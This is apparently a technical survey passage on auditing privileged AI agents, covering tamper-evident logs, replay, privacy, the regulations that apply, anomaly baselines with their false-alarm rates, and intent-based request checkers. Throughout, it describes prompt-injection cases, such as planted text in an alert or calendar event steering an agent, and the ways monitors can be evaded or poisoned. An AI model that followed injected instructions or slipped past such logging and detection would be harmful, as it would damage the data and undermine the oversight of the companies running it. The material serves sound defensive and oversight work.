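Companies make broad claims about their agents, such as "the agent only repairs indexes". Zhao proposes settling four things before anyone reads the logs: the policy and its version, the actions and period the claim covers, the records needed to check it and who writes them, and the rule for deciding whether it is true. A checkable version of the claim could be that every change made through an agent's account on the production database in March was an index creation allowed by version 12 of the slow-query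 scope.

A single reliable entry can contradict this claim. If the database log shows an agent's account deleting rows on 9 March, the claim is false even if half the other records are missing. Supporting the claim is much harder, because the company has to show that the database log is complete for March, that only agents used those accounts, and that every entry complied. If evidence for any of these is missing, Zhao's verdict is "undecidable", and the auditor names the record that would have settled the matter.

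When an agent shares an account, it can be impossible to tell whether its log is complete. In Zhao's example, an agent's signed log lists three emails with attachments, while the mail gateway shows four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth email without logging it, or a person may have used the account. A separate account for each job, as described earlier, would remove most of that doubt.

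Zhao proves that no sound rule can support such a claim from the agent's own records, because a hidden violation could leave those records unchanged. The proofs assume that the agent's side may omit actions but never invents them. A steered agent might do both, so an auditor should also confirm an apparent violation in the gateway or database log. The examples are invented for teaching, and Zhao has not tested the method on a running agent.

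Records can also disappear without an attacker. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) measured how many records were lost when several processes wrote to one log at the same time. The loss was 9.66% with two writers and 31.32% with eight, and nothing reported it. Damaged lines also went unnoticed unless the software counted them separately. This fault is realistic because agent systems often have several gateway processes or sub-agents. A company can avoid it by sending all records through one writer. Each gateway process should also number its records before sending them, so that a missing number reveals a loss on the way.

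The company also has to decide what happens when the log is unavailable. NIST's catalogue includes an optional control that shuts a system down or limits it when logging fails. For the orders database, the gateway could keep allowing reads for a few minutes while it records them locally, but it should refuse changes until the log is available again.

### Detecting changes to a log

Most tamper-evident logs use a hash chain, in which each record includes the hash of the one before it. If someone edits record 7 to name a different table, its hash no longer matches the copy stored in record 8. To hide the edit, they would have to recompute record 8 and every record after it.

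Anyone who controls the whole log can do that, so the latest hash also has to be stored somewhere they can't change. *aiAuthZ* makes this hash available so that a company can copy it to storage that blocks overwriting or to a public log. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) similarly argues that if the company being audited runs the append-only log itself, the auditor still has to trust the company.

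Agent Flight Recorder, the system that Bindschaedler and colleagues built, adds a second structure called a Merkle tree. The recorder takes a batch of records, 100 in most of the tests, and computes a hash for each one. It then hashes those results in pairs and repeats the process until one hash remains. To prove that a record belongs to the batch, the company supplies that record and about seven hashes, and doesn't have to reveal the other 99 records. The recorder then links each batch to the one before:

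root of this batch = hash(top hash of this batch, root of the previous batch)

If someone removes a whole batch, the next root no longer fits.

The recorder publishes each root on a public blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that a hash chain on write-once storage is enough for an internal audit. Publication is useful when two companies dispute what an agent did and never agreed on a third party to hold the evidence. The owner of the orders database is mainly checking its own agent, so it could have a separate team store the roots.

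The recorder also lets a company show an auditor some records and withhold others. It encrypts the content of each record with a separate key, and the chain contains only hashes and basic details such as the time and the tool's name. An auditor investigating three records out of a thousand receives three keys. This protection holds only in a cooperative audit, because the recorder derives the keys for each batch from a single batch key. Anyone who obtains that key, for example through a court order, can read the whole batch.

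### How well Agent Flight Recorder performed

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested the recorder mainly on synthetic data, with up to 10,000 simulated tool calls in a run. They tampered with a log at ten positions and counted how often each layer of protection detected the change.

| Tampering | Hash chain alone | Chain and batches | Chain, batches and published roots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing or deleting a record | 90% | 100% | 100% |
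| Changing the order of records | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Presenting a second version of the log | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The hash chain alone missed changes to the final record, because no later record contained its hash. There were no false alarms. These results follow from how the hashes work, so they should hold for real data too, provided the verifier has the right evidence. For example, if an attacker breaks in and cuts off the end of a log, the verifier needs a copy stored elsewhere to detect it.

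With all its protections, the recorder took a median of 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per record, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for plain logging. Roughly one record in a hundred took up to about 30 milliseconds because it closed a batch and prepared a blockchain transaction. Even 30 milliseconds is short compared with the time it takes to build an index.

Five recorded runs of a real coding agent showed a similar pattern, with about 14 microseconds of extra time per record. The runs contained only 38 actions and no approvals or delegation, so they are weak evidence about privileged work. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* calculates that, at 512 bytes per record, a run with a thousand records needs about half a megabyte of storage, and a million such runs a day need half a terabyte per day. Keeping full database replies could take much more.

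The researchers also planted failures in the simulated data and measured the precision of searches for them, meaning the share of results that were correct. A keyword search of a plain log for the policy check on a destructive command returned 79 results, of which one was correct, a precision of 0.013. A search for a delegated action returned 13 results, also with one correct, a precision of 0.077. Searches on the recorder's structured fields had a precision of 1.0 in both cases.

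This is good evidence that reviewers should be able to search by field, but weaker evidence for this particular recorder. The plain log was also structured JSON, but the researchers searched it as ordinary text. They wrote the queries themselves and acknowledge that some of the improvement came from the search method. A simple log with consistent fields for the task, policy verdict and delegation would probably achieve most of the gain without a hash chain or blockchain.

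Bindschaedler and colleagues state that completeness is not a goal of the design. If a request bypasses the recorder, or someone suppresses it before it enters the log, the remaining records still pass every check. These two limits matter more than any of the measurements, and they make the comparison with the database log necessary even when the gateway's log is tamper-evident.

The recorder also can't guarantee that records written after an attacker takes over its host are true, because the attacker can add false records that the chain will accept. Published roots protect only earlier batches, so some recent records are always exposed. With one record a second and batches of 100, that is up to 100 seconds of history. Batches of ten would reduce it to ten seconds but require ten times as many publications.

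### Why replaying a log differs from replaying a film

Unlike a film, which is the same at every viewing, an agent run again from its log may act differently. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) gives three reasons: the model's replies vary, the tools read data that keeps changing, and a long series of steps rarely repeats exactly. If the team reran the index job, the agent would find the index already there. On the live database, it might also make further changes.

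*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) explains that a hosted model's output can still vary in its least random mode, because the provider processes many requests together and the size of the group affects how the arithmetic rounds. The system therefore reports how often replays produced the same action and doesn't claim to reproduce the run. A local model that handled one request at a time with a fixed random seed did repeat its output exactly, but few companies run their agents that way.

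An agent's good behavior in a second run doesn't show that it behaved well in the first. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) distinguishes a live rerun, where the agent calls its tools again, from a controlled replay, where the test supplies fixed data or replies. A live rerun can show how consistent the agent is, but an auditor can't use it to establish what happened on the night of the alert.

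To reconstruct the original run, a company can save every reply from the model and the tools and play them back. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes a system that does this. When the agent's program makes a request that matches a recorded one, it gets the stored reply, and no new call goes to the model. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) lists the conditions for an accurate playback:

1. The task, code, starting state and settings are the same.
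2. The agent's program always does the same thing when it gets the same inputs.
3. The log contains every model reply, tool result, outside input and scheduling decision that affected the run.
4. The system returns a stored reply only after checking that the request and its position match the log.

A small detail can break these conditions. For example, a program that reads the current time may behave differently during playback. *The Log is the Agent* describes a strict mode that detects this and identifies the event responsible.

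Playback can also test a repair. Chronicle returns some replies from the record while new code handles the rest, so a team could check whether a changed gateway rule would have stopped a bad request. The tests worked for all six recorded failures, but Chawla and Koul simulated the model's side of them, and six cases are too few to show how well the method handles real incidents. If the new code leads the agent to make a request with no recorded reply, the team needs a rule for handling it.

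The example record couldn't support any of this, because it contains hashes of the texts the model read but not the texts themselves or the model's replies. For most privileged jobs, an auditor can learn enough by reading the joined gateway and database records in order. Storing everything needed for playback costs more and puts more private data in the log, so it makes more sense for agents whose mistakes are expensive and hard to explain.

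### Whether to keep the model's reasoning

Many models write out some reasoning before they choose a call. Bindschaedler and colleagues deliberately leave this reasoning out of their log and record only the call that the model proposed. They say that reasoning text differs between providers and versions, may expose private or proprietary information, and may fall under provider contracts that forbid customers to store it.

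Other guidance recommends that developers log an agent's reasoning, including the plans it rejected and how retrieved text influenced its decisions. This can be useful because a rejected plan never produces a request, so neither the gateway nor the database has any trace of it. If an agent considered dropping the orders table and decided against it, the owner would still want to know, because the agent might drop it on the next run.

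This reasoning is no more reliable than an agent's other explanations, since planted text can steer it too. A rejected plan to drop the table is a useful warning, but a statement that the task required a data export doesn't prove that it did.

A reasonable compromise is to store the model's reasoning separately from the request records and treat it as a lead for investigators. The runtime could encrypt it, keep it for a few weeks and put only its hash in the main log. When a provider withholds the reasoning or forbids storing it, a reviewer can still examine the list of texts the model had read.

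### Secrets and personal data in the log

A detailed log of privileged work can become as sensitive as the database. In the index job, the log could contain the customer's text from the alert, sample values from the table's statistics and a token from an error message. Reviewers and monitoring tools need access to this log.

Two optional enhancements in NIST's catalogue can conflict here. One limits the personal data in audit records to elements that a privacy assessment has identified, and the other requires the ability to audit the parameters of queries on personal data. If an agent looks up one customer, the log must identify that customer to be useful, but the identifying detail is itself personal data.

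The gateway can reduce the problem by treating each field differently:

- It should never store passwords, tokens or request headers. The grant number is enough to identify the credential.
- It can store the names of tables and columns in plain text, since a reviewer needs them and they rarely identify anyone.
- It should encrypt customer identifiers and free text, and give reviewers the key only for the records they are investigating.
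- It can keep a count and a hash of the rows the database returned, without the rows themselves.

An ordinary hash doesn't fully hide an email address in a record, because someone who suspects which address it is can hash that address and compare the result. A hash made with a secret key prevents this, as long as the key stays out of the log.

Removing a record breaks the chain, so *aiAuthZ* clears only the encrypted content of old records. Its hashes cover the decision and a digest of the content rather than the encrypted copy, so the chain still passes its checks. A reviewer can then prove that the gateway allowed a request on 5 October but can no longer read the customer's details. The company also has to clear the encrypted content from its backups.

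Agent Flight Recorder can instead make content unreadable by destroying keys. Bindschaedler and colleagues warn that deleting the key for one record isn't enough, because the company can derive it again from the batch key. The recorder derives each batch key from a master secret, so a company that keeps the master secret could recover any key it had deleted. Clearing the encrypted content is therefore a safer way to erase one customer's data. Bindschaedler and colleagues don't claim that destroying keys meets the requirements of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law.

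### What the law and security standards require

None of the main rules requires a video recording of an agent's work. The session audit control in NIST SP 800-53 comes closest. It requires an organisation to be able to "record; view; hear; log" the content of a user's session in circumstances the organisation defines. NIST's explanation, as reproduced in myctrl.tools' *AU-14 Session Audit*, mentions keystrokes, websites visited and file transfers. A record of an agent's requests could count as a "log", though the control was evidently designed for people.

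Session audit supplements ordinary event logging and is meant for limited use. NIST's explanation, as reproduced by Open Security Architecture, describes switching it on in well-defined situations, such as when an organisation suspects a particular person, and consulting lawyers and privacy officials. FedRAMP's three baselines, the sets of controls that cloud services have to meet, all include event logging, the content of records, and the protection and retention of logs, but none includes session audit.

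FedRAMP's most demanding baseline, Class D, has a control that fits unattended agents well, requiring "irrefutable evidence" that a person, or a process acting for a person, performed certain actions, including adding, changing or deleting data. To meet it, a company would need to link each change to a particular agent and to whoever was responsible for the task, which a shared database account alone wouldn't do.

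The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to Zhao, an amending regulation in July 2026 changed the date this duty takes effect to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products covered by Annex I. As adopted in 2024, the Act also requires providers and the organisations using these systems to keep the logs under their control for at least six months.

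The duty depends on an agent's purpose, not on how much privilege it has. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) classifies an agent that screens job applications as high-risk but doesn't put coding and operations agents in that category. An agent that adds indexes to a shop's database would therefore probably fall outside the duty, even though it can do serious damage.

Zhao notes that the Act requires recording but doesn't say which records would settle a particular claim. Technical standards should eventually add detail, but in September 2026 an international standard on AI logging was at the final-draft stage and a European one was awaiting approval. Nannini and colleagues found that the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specific to agents as of early 2026.

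PCI DSS, the payment card industry's security standard, applies if the orders database stores card numbers. Version 4.0.1, from 2024, requires companies to log everything done by individuals with administrative access. They must keep audit logs for at least 12 months, with the latest three months immediately available for analysis. Because the requirement refers to individuals, it may not cover software that acts alone, but a company would be unwise to log its agent less thoroughly than its staff.

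NIST's catalogue leaves each organisation to choose a retention period that supports investigations and meets its legal duties. The company should keep the gateway log and the database log for the same period. If it keeps gateway records for a year but database records for 30 days, nobody can check whether a request made more than 30 days ago bypassed the gateway.

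## Learned baselines of behaviour and the false-alarm problem

A group of agents can produce more request records in a night than a person could read in a month, so a program has to pick out the few that deserve attention. Security teams usually have the program learn what is normal for each account and flag departures from that. An agent's learned baseline is a statistical description of its usual behaviour, built from its past activity.

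*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) contrasts this method, anomaly detection, with signature detection, where someone describes the bad behaviour in advance. Anomaly detection is meant to catch new attacks and abuses of legitimate privileges that are hard to forbid by rule. It is attractive for agents because a steered agent uses valid credentials. However, an attacker can gradually train the system to treat misuse as normal.

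### From Denning's model to an agent's request log

Dorothy Denning published the standard model in 1987. In this model, each action that a subject, such as a user or program, performs on an object leaves an audit record. The system keeps profiles of past activity, such as how often a particular administrator reads a particular table. It compares each new record with the matching profile and raises an alarm if the difference is large.

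The request records described earlier fit this model well. The agent is the subject, the tool call is the action and the orders table is the object. Suppose past slow-query jobs took 12 requests on average, with a standard deviation of 3. If a team sets its limit at three standard deviations above the average, any job with more than 21 requests will trigger an alarm.

Some features of a human profile have no useful equivalent for an agent:

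| Feature | Human administrator | Unattended agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tool frequency | How often she uses each command | How often it calls each tool |
| Arguments | The tables she usually works on | The tables and values in its calls |
| Order | She checks a table before changing it | Which call usually follows which |
| Timing | Pauses between commands | Pauses between calls, which also depend on the model and the server's load |
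| Working hours | Weekdays, nine to five | None, since an alert can start a job at any time |
| Typing | Her speed and rhythm | None |
| Location | Her office or home | The same data centre on every run |

The last three features mainly help to detect an impostor, such as a thief who logs in from another country at midnight. Prompt injection involves no impostor, so the agent's location looks normal. A stolen token might still be used from an unfamiliar address, but a fixed rule can catch that without statistics.

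The remaining features vary in value. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) compared detectors that used only metadata, such as tool names and reply lengths, with detectors that used the text of arguments and replies. The same kind of detector had an AUROC of 0.64 with metadata and 0.92 with text. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random attacked session higher than a random normal one, and guessing gives 0.5. Most of the attacks changed the contents of the calls but not the choice of tools.

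A detector therefore needs some of the customer text that the gateway should encrypt, so a company has to decide whether better detection justifies the extra access. Even with the text, small changes are hard to catch. In one run, Zavrak's detector found about 37% of the attacks that changed only the arguments. An agent that indexes the wrong column would probably be just as hard to detect.

### TraceAegis

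*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that learns from the order and content of tool calls. The detector works from gateway logs and doesn't need the agent's prompt or reasoning.

The system sorts tools into levels by the order in which normal runs use them. Tools that can appear in either order share a level. It then splits each run into short chains. In one example, an agent that directs patients to clinics handles someone with ankle pain and psychological distress. The agent may consult either the orthopaedics tool or the psychiatry tool first, but both orders produce the same two chains.

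Next, a language model summarises similar chains as rules, for instance that knee or arm pain leads to orthopaedics. For each new run, TraceAegis checks that each chain has appeared before, then that the rule's conditions hold. It raises an alarm if either check fails.

Liu and colleagues built a benchmark around the clinic agent and another that submits purchase requests, with 1,300 normal runs and 300 abnormal ones for each agent. Half of the abnormal runs follow an unfamiliar sequence, and the rest follow a familiar sequence with the wrong content, such as sending a patient with foot pain to an ear, nose and throat clinic.

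With the best model for each agent, TraceAegis caught 96.3% of the abnormal clinic runs and 93.3% of the abnormal purchasing runs. DeepSeek-V3, the model used for the clinic result, caught only 77.7% when it judged the runs without TraceAegis. Without the splitting step, the share of clinic alarms that were correct fell from 96.7% to 65.0%, because the rules mixed several kinds of visit together.

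The published figures imply that the tests used equal numbers of normal and abnormal runs, and that TraceAegis raised false alarms on about 3% of normal clinic runs and 6% of normal purchasing runs. These rates look small in a test where half the runs are abnormal.

Liu and colleagues also tested TraceAegis on a company's vulnerability-detection agent while an internal team attacked it. In one attack, text in a configuration file led the agent to write its report before checking the code. The system caught 132 of 140 planted sequence anomalies. This is useful evidence from a working system, but that count doesn't show how often ordinary work would set off an alarm.

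TraceAegis also never discards a learned relationship between tools. If the runs it learns from include an attack, the attacker's sequence stays in the baseline until someone rebuilds it.

### Why an agent's normal changes

The clinic and purchasing agents follow fairly regular workflows, but the work of an agent that repairs databases is less regular. It might create indexes for three weeks and then need to drop a broken one, a sequence that has never appeared before. A detector that flags every unfamiliar sequence will stop the agent whenever an unusual problem requires one.

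Switching an agent to a new model can change its behaviour even on routine jobs. Sanna (2025) collected 1,198 runs from agents using six models for *Cross-LLM Generalization of Behavioral Backdoor Detection in AI Agent Supply Chains*. Half the runs contained a simulated attack through poisoned examples or tampered tools. Detectors trained on one model's runs were 92.7% accurate on that model but 49.2% accurate on the others, no better than chance.

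Timing was the least stable feature, with a standard deviation across models of more than 80% of the average. The order of calls varied much less. When Sanna trained one detector on all six models and told it which model had produced each run, accuracy recovered to 90.6%. That helps a company that uses several models, but when a model is updated, the company has no past runs from the new version.

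*OpenClawBench* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for a detector trained on runs from five models and tested on a sixth. Its F1 score, which combines the share of anomalies caught with the share of alarms that were correct, was 0.767, compared with 0.793 when the training data included the sixth model. Training on several models probably helps a detector learn what the models have in common. The detectors in both experiments also had labelled examples of bad runs, which a baseline built only from normal activity lacks.

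A company may not know that its model has changed, because a provider can switch an API name to a newer version without telling customers. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites tests of ChatGPT-5 run two months apart through the same API name. The balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations reversed between them.

Choosing a dated version of a model may not keep its behaviour stable. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports opposite results from the same experiment on one dated version of GPT-4o in May and June 2026. The paper attributes the difference to a silent update, but this is a single case and the provider hasn't confirmed the update. In *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed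 one the next, though ordinary randomness could explain that.

Prompt changes have similar effects, as the earlier experiment with labelled tools showed. If a team tells its database agent to retry failed calls, the number of requests per job may suddenly double, and every job will look abnormal.

*Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes suspending an agent whenever its model version changes, discarding the old baseline and building a new one before the agent returns to work. This is safer than comparing new behaviour with the old baseline. Running the new version on a copy of the database first, while the old version keeps working, would be less disruptive, but there is no time for that when a provider updates the model without notice.

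### How many alarms are correct

Even with a stable baseline, most alarms will be false if attacks are rare. The share of alarms that are correct depends on the share of tasks that attackers hijack (h), the share of hijacked tasks the detector catches (d) and the share of normal tasks that set off an alarm (f).

correct share = h × d / (h × d + (1 − h) × f)

Suppose attackers hijack one task in 1,000, and the detector catches 90% of hijacked tasks with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Of 100,000 tasks, 100 are hijacked and the detector catches 90 of them. It also raises 999 false alarms on the 99,900 normal tasks. Only 90 of the 1,089 alarms, or about 8%, are correct.

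A detector that caught every hijacked task would raise that share only to 9%. Reducing false alarms helps far more. For half its alarms to be correct, the detector would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.09%, or one in every 1,110 normal tasks.

Axelsson made this argument with a small computer network that had two intrusions and a million audit records a day. Each intrusion affected ten records, so about one record in 50,000 was related to an intrusion. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be correct. The anomaly detectors Axelsson compared had false-alarm rates at least ten times higher.

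Published results for agents are also far from the necessary rate. The table applies the formula to several of these results, assuming one hijacked task in 1,000.

| Detector and test | Attacks or anomalies caught | False-alarm rate | Correct alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 90% | 1% | 8% |
| TraceAegis, clinic agent | 96.3% | 3.3% | 2.8% |
| TraceAegis, purchasing agent | 93.3% | 6.0% | 1.5% |
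| Zavrak's XGBoost detector, RAS-Eval data | 92.7% | 7.1% | 1.3% |
| Zavrak's random forest detector, ATBench data | 61.3% | 21.1% | 0.3% |
| Rate needed to be right half the time | 90% | 0.09% | 50% |

The one-in-1,000 figure is an assumption, and nobody has a reliable estimate for agents in ordinary companies. Based on the TraceAegis clinic result, about 23% of alarms would be correct if the rate were one in 100, and about 0.3% if it were one in 10,000.

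*Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (Leong, 2026) evaluates a rule that flags a run when the agent looks something up in its memory and then sends data out. An attacker who has planted instructions in the memory often needs that sequence, but agents also follow it in ordinary work, such as looking up a colleague's address before sending an email. The rule flagged between 24.7% and 57.6% of harmless runs, depending on the model. If one run in 100 were an attack, at most 3.85% of alarms would be correct. Leong had previously recommended the rule as a first filter and withdrew that advice after these results.

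A detector with a 1% false-alarm rate per request will raise at least one false alarm in about 18% of normal tasks with 20 requests, if the errors are independent. A buyer should therefore ask a vendor for the false-alarm rate per task.

It is also hard to prove that a detector has reached a false-alarm rate of 0.09%. As a rule of thumb, a team needs about 3,300 normal tasks with no false alarms to be reasonably confident. An agent that handles ten slow-query alerts a night would take 11 months to complete that many. Its model or prompt would probably change first, and the count would have to start again.

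### When nobody is there to check the alarm

Axelsson worried that a security officer who received mostly false alarms would learn to ignore them all. At night there may be no officer on duty, so the company has to decide in advance what an alarm does. Stopping the job interrupts legitimate work whenever the alarm is false, but only adding a line to a morning report gives a hijacked agent hours to finish.

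With the 1% detector, a company that runs 1,000 tasks a night would stop 11.1 good tasks for each hijacking it catches. Automatic stopping is therefore worthwhile only if a hijacked task would do more than about 11 times as much harm as interrupting a good one.

That condition is easy to meet for an agent that can export customer records. An automatic stop can add less when permissions are tighter, so the condition is harder to meet for the index job, where the task scope already prevents the agent from dropping the table or reading customer data. A hijacked agent could create a useless index, while a false alarm could leave the shop slow until morning.

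Attackers can also exploit the fact that an alarm stops the agent. A customer who can write text that the agent reads might not be able to steal anything, but could make the agent behave oddly enough to set off an alarm. Doing this every night would prevent the repairs.

A company can make the same detector more useful by acting on its alarms only for riskier tasks. Suppose an alarm can stop a task only if the agent has read outside text and then asked for extra permission, and attackers have hijacked one in 50 such tasks. If the detector performs as well on this group, about 65% of its alarms will be correct. The company could also respond to an alarm with a milder measure, such as refusing the extra permission but letting the agent continue within its original scope.

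### Where baselines still help

A departure from normal behaviour is more useful as a warning sign when it coincides with another one. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) simulates a company with 200 employees and about 415,000 logged events a day. Behaviour baselines alone caught 56% of attacks but raised 317 false alarms a day. When limited to ten false alarms a day, the baselines caught 7% of attacks.

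Rules tuned to the company's normal work caught 52% within the same limit. A system that combined those rules with weak signals about the same person or program caught 63%, and one that also followed links between them caught 71%. The simulation had unusually complete logs and no AI agents, so these figures are probably higher than they would be in practice. They still support using a baseline to add weight to other evidence, such as a refused request or a database entry with no matching gateway record.

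Baselines can also reveal that the model has changed. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) tested a monitor that sent its own requests to a model every hour and compared the results over time. The monitor detected every deliberate change at the next check except a small change to the setting that controls randomness, which took 18 checks. Because the monitor sends its own requests, an unusual night of database problems doesn't affect its results. The team could treat an alert from it as a reason to distrust the agent's old baseline.

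A similar comparison is useful before a planned update. *AgentAssay* (2026) reduces each run to 14 numbers describing features such as the tools the agent used, then compares runs before and after a change. A team could give both versions of the agent the same 50 slow-query jobs on a copy of the database. If the new version reads twice as many tables, the team can find out why during working hours, before deploying it.

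Baselines also work well for reviewing a month of records at once, when a false alarm takes a reviewer a few minutes and doesn't interrupt any jobs. For example, a steady rise in the number of unusable indexes might not look abnormal in any single job but would be clear across several hundred.

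## Checking each request against the declared task

A learned baseline describes an agent's usual behavior, which changes whenever its model or prompt does. A company can instead state in advance what a job allows and flag any other request. This statement describes the job, so it stays valid when the model changes.

Calvin Ko and colleagues at the University of California, Davis, developed this idea in the 1990s for Unix programs that run with administrator rights. These programs had many weaknesses, and the misuse detectors of the time could recognise only attacks on known ones. *Specification-based Detection for Unix Privileged Programs* (Ko, 1995) proposes writing down how each program should behave, given its function and the system's security policy, and reporting any violation. A prototype detected several known attacks as they happened.

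A Unix program can keep one specification for as long as it is in use because its job stays the same, but an agent needs a new specification for each task. An agent's declared intent is a machine-readable statement, fixed before work begins, of what a task or agent is for and what it may do.

### A declaration for the index job

A declaration for the slow-query alert might look like this:

```json
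{
  "task": "t-7731",
  "purpose": "speed up the slow query on the orders table",
  "steps": [
    {
      "name": "inspect",
      "tools": ["read_statistics", "list_indexes"],
      "table": "orders"
    },
    {
      "name": "build",
      "tools": ["create_index"],
      "table": "orders",
      "after": "inspect",
      "max_successes": 1
    }
  ]
}
```

The declaration repeats the tools and the table from the task scope and adds a purpose, an order for the steps and a limit of one new index.

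Suppose the agent inspects the table and asks for an index on the customer and date columns. Once that index exists, text planted in the alert leads the agent to ask for another one, on the delivery notes. The gateway can check both calls with ordinary code:

| Check | Index on customer and date | Index on delivery notes |
|---|---|---|
| Does a step list this tool? | Yes | Yes |
| Is the "inspect" step complete? | Yes | Yes |
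| Is the table "orders"? | Yes | Yes |
| Is the number of new indexes still below the limit? | Yes | No |
| Result | Allow | Refuse |

The task scope alone would allow the index on delivery notes, since it permits creating an index on this table. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) calls this an intent-tool mismatch, meaning that the agent's fixed permissions cover the call but the current request doesn't.

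The checker needs no past runs, so it works on the agent's first night. It also wouldn't come to accept needless indexes after the agent had created them for a month, as a baseline might. However, some slow queries need two indexes, and the checker would still refuse the second. The owner can at least find the rule responsible and change it for later jobs.

For a recurring alert, a person can write the declaration along with the prepared scope. For a free-text task, a model usually has to write it and may misread the request. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* separates two guarantees. Its "intent certificates" can only narrow an agent's existing permissions, even if they are wrong, but they confine the agent to what the user asked for only if they describe the request correctly.

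*EPISTEME* (2026) has the agent declare its own intent by giving a type and a reason with every shell command. The surrounding software runs the command, compares the files before and after, and records any conflict between the declaration and the effects. This could expose a command that the agent called a lookup but that changed a file. This check can't replace a declaration fixed in advance, because the comparison comes after the command has run, and a steered agent can describe a harmful command accurately.

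### From a request to an intent graph

Doron Shavit of Silverfort, an identity-security company, built a checker that uses a model to write the declaration and ordinary code to enforce it. Shavit (2026), in *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*, calls the declaration an intent graph and defines it as G = (V, E, Λ, Π, R):

- V is the set of steps in the task.
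- E is a set of arrows between steps. An arrow from one step to another means that the later step can't start until the earlier one is complete.
- Λ lists the tools that each step may use.
- Π gives each step a test for the arguments of its calls, such as whether the recipient is the person the user named.
- R records whether a step may happen more than once.

GPT-5.2 writes the graph before the agent starts. It receives the user's request, the agent's standing instructions and a list of all available tools, but nothing the agent has read, so text planted in an email can't add a tool to the graph. The model must leave out any tool the task doesn't plausibly need, and it may restrict an argument only to values that the request determines.

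The checker then takes each call through four checks:

1. It looks for a step that lists the tool and whose earlier steps are complete. If there is none, it blocks the call.
2. It runs the argument test of each matching step. If every test fails, it flags the call.
3. It works out which later steps the call would unlock, and blocks the call if one of them looks like a serious administrative operation.
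4. It flags the call if its arguments repeat text from another call that failed a check in the previous 30 seconds.

A call that passes all four goes ahead. A block refuses the call outright, while a flag can send it for review.

In one test case, a user asks who else is coming to a networking event and requests their email addresses and a summary. The graph contains only calendar and contact lookups. The event's description includes an instruction to email an attacker, which the agent obeyed in the original run. The checker would have blocked that email at the first check because no step in the graph lists the email tool.

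Writing a graph took a median of 3.6 seconds, and checking a call took about six millionths of a second. The checker accepted only a limited set of expressions in argument tests, and in preliminary runs it silently discarded about a quarter of the tests the model had written. After Shavit extended the set, all 340 tests were valid.

### Replaying attacks from AgentDojo

Shavit tested the checker on AgentDojo, the benchmark used earlier to test Progent. It has 97 ordinary tasks: 40 in an office workspace, 21 in Slack, 20 in travel and 16 in banking. After an attacked run, code inspects the simulated environment to determine whether the attack achieved its goal.

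In these tests, Shavit replayed published logs of a GPT-4o model from May 2024 instead of running the checker alongside a live agent. The logs included one normal run of each task and 629 attacked runs. An attack counted as stopped if the checker would have flagged or blocked its first malicious call. Shavit used 21 of the tasks to make design choices and the other 76 for the results.

On those 76 tasks, attacks succeeded in 45.7% of runs without a defence and in 3.3% with the full checker. The checker also flagged or blocked at least one call in 40.4% of normal tasks, which is far too many for overnight work.

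The list of tools provided most of the protection. On its own, it reduced attack success to 10.2% and blocked 16.2% of normal tasks. Adding the argument tests lowered attack success to 5.5%, and adding the order of steps lowered it to 3.3%. The order rules removed only 2.2 percentage points of attack success but almost doubled the share of normal tasks blocked, from 16.2% to 31.1%. An agent can often do legitimate steps in an order that the model didn't predict, so a declaration should fix the order only where a call made too early would do harm.

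Many of the other false alarms were harmless lookups. In one set of graphs, 32 of the 73 flagged normal calls only read the user's own data, such as Slack messages. Shavit therefore exempted 44 tools that read such data and send nothing out, reasoning that a planted lookup does no harm until the agent writes or sends something. The tool that fetches web pages stayed under the checks because a web address can carry data out. When Shavit exempted that tool too, attack success under the full checker rose from 2.0% to 5.8%.

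These last two figures use a different measure. Many attacks begin with a lookup, such as an email search, which the checker now deliberately allows. Shavit therefore also counted how often the checker stopped the first malicious call that wrote or sent something. Shavit added this measure after seeing how exempting lookups affected the original one, and reports both. The table uses the new measure.

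| Checks, with lookups exempt | Attacks that succeeded | Normal tasks flagged or blocked | Normal tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of tools | 9.6% | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| List of tools and argument tests | 4.3% | 25.4% | 8.8% |
| Full checker | 2.0% | 31.6% | 23.2% |

Shavit prefers the version with the list of tools and argument tests. Its results are 4.3% attack success and 8.8% of normal tasks blocked, but an unattended agent can't have both. The 4.3% figure is correct only if every flagged call is stopped, while the 8.8% leaves out tasks with flags but no blocks. With nobody to review the flags, the gateway has to treat all flagged calls the same way. Refusing them keeps attack success at 4.3% but interrupts 25.4% of normal tasks. Allowing them makes the argument tests useless, so the results are the same as for the list of tools alone, with 9.6% attack success and 8.8% of normal tasks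 blocked.

Exempting lookups also needs more care with privileged agents. In AgentDojo the data usually belongs to the user who set the task, but an agent on the orders database may be able to read thousands of customers' records. Shavit acknowledges that the checks would miss an attack that leaks data through reads alone. For the index job, the gateway could exempt reads of the orders table's statistics and index list, but no others.

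### A reasoning model as reviewer

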